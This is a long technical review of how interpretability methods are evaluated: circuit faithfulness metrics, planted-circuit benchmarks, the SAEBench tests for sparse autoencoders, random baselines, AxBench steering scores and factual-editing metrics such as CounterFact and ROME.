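The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and tests methods on entities or prompts held out from training. For held-out entities in Llama2-7B, replacing the whole activation vector scored 40.5%, SAEs 48.6% and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS trained for both Cause and Iso scored 60.1%. These scores are less impressive given that an intervention that does nothing would score about 50%. Its Cause would be near 0 and its Iso near 1, because the model already answers most of the test prompts correctly. As with the classifier that flags nothing, the two scores need to be read separately. Larger features generally raise Cause and lower Iso.

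A low Iso may also be a fact about the model. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although they trained in different ways. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that some attributes may not be separable in the model at all. (RAVEL has since become one of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs.)

### How the replacement changes the score

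All of these tests depend on what researchers replace the original activations with. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components or connections, what values to use, which tokens to replace them at, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to replace the circuit or everything else. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

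The researchers who first described the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They had replaced each component's activations with averages, except at the tokens where the circuit includes that component. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one by one. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing activations at every token lowered it, and taking values from a single other sentence instead of an average generally lowered it too. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the circuit as originally described, which replaced connections and took account of the specified tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

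The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 points on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of increase on the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences, which matters to anyone explaining a particular output.

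Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything the component does, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only what distinguishes one sentence from another. So a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name should use zeros, and one who wants only the components that choose between names should use averages.

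The same ambiguity affects models whose programs are known. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input has no effect, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. An earlier comparison counted this connection as part of the true circuit, even though the three search methods it tested used replacements from other inputs. All three appeared to make mistakes. When the true circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the methods, and two of the methods were adapted to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

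### Whether there is one circuit to find

Even with a fixed replacement method, more than one circuit may explain a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. In a larger experiment, the median network had 38 such explanations when its hidden layers had two neurons and 910,000 when they had five. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

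Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of alternative circuits, so large models, which share components among many tasks, might have fewer. The test was also lenient, because a circuit passed if it gave the right outputs by itself, whether or not the rest of the network contributed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out, which is close to demanding completeness.

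*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) later found the same problem in ordinary language models. In three model families, it took groups of neurons that were sufficient for answering a question and tested every subset. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. If it is only used to predict or control the model, any circuit that works will do. The choice of circuit matters more when a company has to tell a regulator how its model reaches decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers that case. It varies seven defensible analytic choices and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Two honest analysts could therefore give the regulator different explanations of the same model.

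The same method can also find different circuits when it is run on different samples of data. Researchers measure the overlap between two circuits with IoU, the ratio also used for neuron descriptions. Two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common score 60/140, or 0.43. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 examples from the same set of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit in each. EAP-IG, the method that did best in MIB, is known to find significantly different circuits when the data are resampled like this. The paper's own method, CEAP, was more stable. Its circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG, so the stability did not come from always returning the same irrelevant connections.

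*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, attributes much of the instability to how researchers find circuits. They average each component's importance over a limited sample of inputs and then apply a cut-off. Importance varies from input to input even when it is measured exactly, and a small change in the average can push a connection over the cut-off and into the circuit. The comparison treats all connections alike, so it may understate how stable the important ones are. *CIRCUS* (2026) tries to find the stable connections by repeating the search under many settings and recording how often each connection appears. That frequency depends on which settings the analyst tries, and the evidence so far comes from models with one or two billion parameters and short factual prompts.

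### What planted circuits can validate

Ordinary networks have no agreed circuit, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with planted circuits. Eighty-five implement short programs, and one implements a simplified Mary-and-John circuit.

Compiling the programs directly would give odd networks in which most weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues train ordinary-looking networks instead. The training goals are for the network to give the right output, to respond to interchange interventions on the circuit as the program would, and to keep its output unchanged when they replace a component outside the circuit. Without the third goal, components outside the intended circuit contributed to the computation.

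Gupta and colleagues then compared search methods by AUC on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to mask. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and a third method, EAP-IG.

Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because of how the researchers planted the circuits. They trained each network until it passed every intervention test, which left very small gradients, and EAP depends on gradients. On the ordinary models in MIB, EAP was often close to the best method by CMD. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst case, so they think a method that fails on it can't be trusted on large models. The EAP result suggests that a method can also fail because the benchmark's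 networks have a quirk that ordinary models don't share.

On MIB's planted Mary-and-John model, exact patching had an AUC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random scores, although it had the best CMD and CPR of all the methods for the same task in GPT-2. This is a single planted model, and the small number of examples may again partly explain the low AUC, but the results show that a method can do well at reproducing a real model's behaviour and still do badly at finding a planted circuit.

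The circuit planted in each InterpBench network is the right answer only for some ways of replacing components' outputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeros unreliable. Each network also performs just one small algorithm. A good score on InterpBench is evidence that a method can recover a single, sharply separated mechanism, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model with thousands of overlapping ones.

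## Sparse autoencoders tested on several uses

Researchers can use the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) for description, detection, editing and discovery, so they can score its dictionary of features on each use and see whether the scores agree.

### The training objective and its two proxies

An SAE takes in x, the list of activations at one layer of a language model on one token. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list h, with one number per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction in the space of activations and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in h. The sum is the reconstruction x̂. In the standard design,

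h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and b. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers usually judge the finished SAE by the same two quantities. They measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. For reconstruction they use the error itself, or they feed the reconstruction back into the model and see how well it still predicts text:

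loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the model's average error in predicting the next token. H_orig is the error of the intact model, H* is the error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the error when zeros replace them. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the SAE recovers 0.96 of the loss.

Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity are both proxies, because hardly anyone wants the reconstruction for its own sake. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It could keep a separate feature for every activation pattern the model produces, which would explain nothing.

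### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a feature stop activating where it should. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), on the benchmark's website, give the example of two features, "starts with S" and the word "short". Suppose the model represents the initial letter by a direction s and the word by a direction t at right angles to it, both of length one, so that its activations on "short" are s + t. Two dictionaries can reconstruct them perfectly:

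| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | s, and t | s, and a blend of s and t |
| Active on "snake" | s | s |
| Active on "short" | s and t | the blend only |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it. The "short" feature has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, so the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on the word "short". The same can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

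Absorption is hard to predict. A "starts with S" feature might activate on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looks only at texts where it activates will not see the gap. A monitor built on the feature would miss those words, and switching the feature off would not remove the information that they start with S.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built a benchmark of eight tests to measure such faults directly, along with performance on tasks closer to how people use SAEs.

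| Test | What it takes in | What it computes | Use it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web text | How well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations | Treating the SAE as a stand-in for the model |
| Automated interpretability | Passages that do and don't activate a feature | How accurately a language model with a description of the feature tells them apart | Describing features |
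| Sparse probing | Labelled texts for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language | Accuracy of a probe that sees only the one, two or five most relevant features | Detecting a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Single tokens made of English letters | Share of the first-letter information carried by features other than the main ones for that letter | Relying on a feature to activate whenever its concept is present |
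| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Whether swapping features changes one attribute and leaves the others alone | Editing one fact |
| Unlearning | Questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects | Lowest biology accuracy reachable while accuracy on the rest stays above 99% | Removing knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier trained on biased data | How much of the lost accuracy returns when researchers switch off a few features | Repairing a biased classifier |
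| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Probes for several classes | Whether switching off one class's features harms only that class's probe | Removing one concept cleanly |

For SCR, the researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for instance, every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns gender along with profession. They switch off the features most closely tied to gender, 20 of them in the main results, and test the classifier on a balanced set:

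SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right concept − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the ideal classifier reaches 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. TPP, which doesn't require biased data, is the average fall in accuracy of the targeted class's probe minus the average fall in the others. If switching off the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the difference is 0.25.

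Some of the tests have weaknesses common in classifier evaluation. The automated interpretability test measures a judge's plain accuracy at identifying which of 14 passages activate a feature. Ten of the passages are random and rarely activate it, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

### A worse reconstruction and a better tool

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used seven designs: ReLU (the standard one above), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, so differences in score come from the design and settings.

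Most newer SAE designs aim to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, whereas Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of generality at once. On Gemma-2-2B, they did slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction, but with the largest dictionaries and L0 between 40 and 200 they scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. A researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore have rejected the Matryoshka SAE, which separated concepts best.

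The ranking of other designs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs do better than P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstruction, yet the largest ones, with L0 above 200, have the best scores for probing with a single feature. Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage above an L0 of 200, and they did not lead on SCR on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

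The best sparsity also depends on the test. Fewer active features often make descriptions more accurate, while more active features improve reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores, and reduce absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be highest at intermediate sparsity. The difference between SCR and TPP is surprising because both measure how switching off features affects a probe, and the researchers have no firm explanation for it. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Dictionary size involves a similar tradeoff. Larger dictionaries improve reconstruction and descriptions but, in most designs other than Matryoshka, worsen absorption and SCR scores.

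An SAE can score well on a test because of a defect. In December 2024 the team reported that ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than newer designs. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They now think the first batch scored well because many of its features were dead, meaning they never activated.

### Why the results stay separate

Karvonen and colleagues choose not to combine the eight results into one number. Users care about different things, the tests differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Rescaling and averaging can address the differences in scale and noise, but choosing weights is harder. For example, someone removing dangerous knowledge has no reason to accept a worse result on that task in exchange for neater descriptions.

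In replies to the benchmark's LessWrong announcement (2024), Bogdan Ionut Cirstea wondered whether automated AI researchers could use the tests as proxies to search for better SAEs, and whether adding more tests would help. Karvonen thought SAEs might be a good early target for this, because training six of them with 16,000 features each costs about one dollar. Neel Nanda, a co-author, added that anyone trying it should compute the activations once and save them.

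Cirstea's proposal doesn't need a single score if the search looks for SAEs that do better on some tests and no worse on any other, an example he gave. As with classifiers, this rules out some candidates without having to weight the tests, but it doesn't settle whether to prefer an SAE that is better for editing or one that is better for description. A search could also exploit flaws in the tests, much as dead features once made ReLU SAEs look better than they were, and it would do so far more often than a researcher working by hand.

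### Against simpler methods

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, but a practitioner who wants to detect something needs to know whether any SAE is worth using. The paper acknowledges that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which it keeps for coverage.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five ordinary kinds of probe, all trained directly on the model's activations. For each task, the practitioner picks the probe with the best AUC on validation data and measures its AUC on fresh test data. The researchers added probes trained on SAE features to the quiver and checked whether the test AUC rose. This is a fairer test than counting how often an SAE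 probe beats the ordinary ones, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one will do so on the test data by luck.

With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, since a short list of meaningful features should be easier to learn from. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and corrupted up to half the labels. For corrupted labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation data were corrupted too. On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

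They also did worse when the inputs changed. An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, so its description was too broad, which tests in English alone could not show.

Weak baselines had made SAEs look better in earlier work. When SAE probes could use every token in a text and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks. This dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024,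 probing performance rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being. The two studies share authors, including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so they are not fully independent. Both also test detection, and poor results there don't establish whether SAEs are useful for other tasks.

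### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. They attribute SAEs' weaker results on detection to lost information. An SAE's features are computed from the model's activations but leave some information out, so a probe on the features has less information to use than a probe on the activations. For steering, they cite a comparison in which prompting did better than SAEs.

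They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. One study asked what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or standard topic modelling, and human raters found them more helpful.

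In the other main example, a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Using a close relative of SAEs, researchers found that features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. A probe for "rabbit" might have found the same thing, but someone would have had to think of training one.

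Errors matter less when a feature is used to suggest a concept, because the researcher can then label the headlines for that concept directly and discard the feature. The researcher can see from these labels if the feature was unreliable. In detection, decisions are based on the feature's output, so its errors directly affect the results.

Results from the probing study make the division less clear. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and the SAE feature that best separated them responded mostly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space, a flaw they had not known about. The SAE helped them find an unknown concept, but ordinary logistic regression could find it too. When they ran their regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly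 to punctuation.

However, they ran that check after they had learned from the SAE what to look for, and they see one possible advantage for SAEs. An SAE can break the difference between two sets of texts into several features, whereas an ordinary probe finds a single, coarse pattern. Testing whether that usually leads people to more discoveries would require the kind of comparison the headline study made. Peng and colleagues report no simpler method for the rhyming example. They also accept that progress on known concepts is possible, and that someone who thinks steering is the most important problem will be less impressed by their distinction.

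### Random baselines

If SAE scores show that training has found real features, an SAE with random parts should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first has fixed random feature directions, so training can only adjust when each feature activates. The second lets the directions move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The third has a fixed random encoder, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The results are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

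| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also nearly the same for the trained SAE (0.90) and the one with directions near their random start (0.88). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the large number of features explains much of the probing result. Among tens of thousands of random features, a few will correlate with "positive review" by chance, and the test picks the best one.

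The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does as well as the trained SAEs on all of them. With three training runs per SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. At a later layer, the trained SAE scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the baselines scored about 0.49 to 0.51, but all of these are close to the score for doing nothing, so their similarity is weak evidence that the baselines are as good.

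The best-scoring baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point, while a purely random direction in this model would typically have about 0.02. This leaves a lot of room for learning, but learning can't fully explain the baseline's scores. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 cuts that 0.6 to about 0.3, yet it lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

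Karvonen and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on a language model with random weights. Sparse probing and SCR scores were much lower than for SAEs on the trained model, as they should be. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly lower, so latents can be described accurately even when the model has learned nothing. TPP scores were higher on the random model, but the probes there were less accurate to begin with, and the researchers warn against comparing the two models on this metric.

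Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. These percentages may not apply to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, and TopK had no such advantage on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

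The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, because those contribute most to reconstruction. This is a problem for discovery in particular. Checking the concepts an SAE proposes, as Peng and colleagues recommend, would remove false leads but could not reveal a rare feature that the SAE never learned.

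## Changing a model's behaviour

Researchers alter models when they steer a chatbot, correct a fact or make a model forget something dangerous. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the requirements with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After a successful edit, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", gives the same answer when the wording changes, and still says the Louvre is in Paris. It should also still write normal sentences. A model can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, one that answers "Rome" to every question is right about the Eiffel Tower under any wording but wrong about the Louvre. An unedited model is still right about the Louvre, even though it has not learned the new fact.

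### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) in *AxBench*. They used the instruction-following versions of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and intervened at two layers of each. For each of the four model-layer pairs, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature descriptions and had a language model write training examples with and without each concept.

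To test a method, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and had it respond while they steered it towards the concept at 14 different strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A language model acting as judge rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

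overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a pancake recipe.

| Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge with no recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
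| A recipe that brings in the bridge, clumsily | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |

The ordinary mean does not distinguish between the three responses, although only the last does what the developer wanted. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the ordinary mean of a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. An unsteered model could score about 50 just by writing coherently.

The harmonic mean doesn't show why a method failed. A method can average close to zero because it is too weak to introduce the concept or because it is so strong that it ruins the text. Wu and colleagues therefore also plotted each rating separately. Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction, while in the earlier layers the concept rating rose and then fell.

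### Good detectors are often poor at steering

The benchmark also tests detection, using about 72 new passages per concept. Some are deliberately hard, such as passages that use a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four settings for the nine methods evaluated on both tests.

| Method | What it uses | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Average activations with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
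| Probe | The weights of a trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt | A language model's judgement for detection, a written instruction for steering | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | The SAE feature that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SSV | A vector trained to make the model write about the concept | 0.912 | 0.026 |
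| LAT | The main direction among differences between pairs of examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | The SAE feature whose published description is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | The main direction of variation among examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The rank correlation between the detection and steering scores is only 0.33. The top three detectors are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the probe's. The two SAE rows are the most direct comparison because they use the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature that detects best raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Fine-tuning has only a steering score, which ranged from 0.615 to 0.741 depending on the version and was higher than that of every method that works on activations.

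A direction that is good for reading a concept can be bad for changing it. For example, suppose unit A's activation is the strength of a concept plus the formality of the text, and unit B's is the formality alone. A probe can read the concept perfectly by subtracting B from A. But steering along that direction raises A and lowers B, so it also changes the formality. If texts with and without the concept are equally formal, their average activations differ only in unit A, and steering along that difference changes the concept without affecting the formality.

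*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar pattern in three language models. In all six main combinations tested, the direction that steered best within a family of possible directions was closer to the difference between averages than the direction that probed best. The study covers three concepts, mostly at one layer per model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a more extreme example from work on hallucination. One direction separated fake from real cases with an AUC of 1.000, but the direction used for intervention reached only about 0.7. The angle between the two directions did not predict how steerable a behaviour was, so steering seems to need direct testing.

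### Later results on steering

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, close to the original results of 1.075 and 1.072.

The SAE result has changed more. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the SAE score. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, SAEs outperformed every other method that works on activations, and at the other layer they reached 90.7% of the best score. Few features both indicated an input well and strongly influenced the output, which helps explain why SAE-A gained nothing.

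Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features using the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but not to prompting. They had selected features mainly by how well they detected a tag, and adding a test of each feature's effect on the output helped only modestly. These results may not show that good detectors generally steer well, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each site, so they could drop any concept that no feature fitted. Wu and colleagues chose the concept first and then looked for a feature. Prompting also scored higher with Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are easier for a model to understand than descriptions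 of SAE features.

They also doubt the judge, which sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that matched the label. Because the scores are combined with a harmonic mean, each such mistake reduces the overall score to 0. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the test material because many of the concepts are very fine-grained and the instructions are a general sample, not designed to test any particular concept.

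In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompting changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate prompting by varying its strength from token to token, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Whether it is better overall depends on what else researchers measure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with 15 metrics, which include general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to attempts to get harmful answers. For each metric, arranged so that higher is better, they computed

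side effect = score of the unsteered model − score of the steered model

Every activation-based method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. For example, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the larger model, but with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect metrics. This result depends on how Yang and colleagues combined the side effects. A developer who needs the strongest possible effect might still choose steering and accept the side effects.

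They also tested steering on related inputs by training each method in English and then giving the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often persisted in the other languages, but side effects tended to get worse, especially on relevance and fluency. A developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed the worse side effects.

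### Scoring an edited fact

For factual edits, the usual metrics come from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their dataset, CounterFact, has 21,919 false statements to insert, such as one that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After each edit they compared the probabilities of the new answer and the old one:

efficacy = share of edited prompts on which the new answer is more probable

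paraphrase = the same share on reworded prompts

neighbourhood = share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old, correct answer is still more probable

A harmonic mean combines the three measures. The results for GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, include constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move; MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes; and ROME, which writes the new fact into a single layer.

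| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning had perfect efficacy, but its combined score was barely above the unedited model's because it also changed the answers for most similar subjects. An ordinary mean would have given it 69.0, slightly ahead of MEND at 68.3.

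The neighbourhood score can detect unintended changes to other facts only if those facts are closely related to the edited one. On an older dataset that tested a randomly chosen unrelated fact, every method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model, so the test could not reveal such changes. A harder version of the neighbourhood test puts the edit before the question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", which makes the model more likely to repeat "Rome".

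Meng and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of word pairs and triples, which drops when a model repeats itself. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-J's score from 622 to 388, while ROME and constrained fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. Yet 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning, a difference the metric did not capture.

A high score on all of these metrics does not mean that the model has fully learned the edited fact. For example, editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement, that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

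### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues designed ROME after locating facts by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut this to 0.001, then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. On average over many facts, the middle layers mattered most, and edits there also worked best.

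Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at several different layers. For each fact and layer they compared

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p intact − p noised)

rewrite score = (q after − q before) / (1 − q before)

where p is the probability of the true answer and q that of the new, false one. If restoring some activations raised "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

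If tracing showed where to edit, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% of variance explained by layer choice may mostly reflect how badly edits to the last layer work, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

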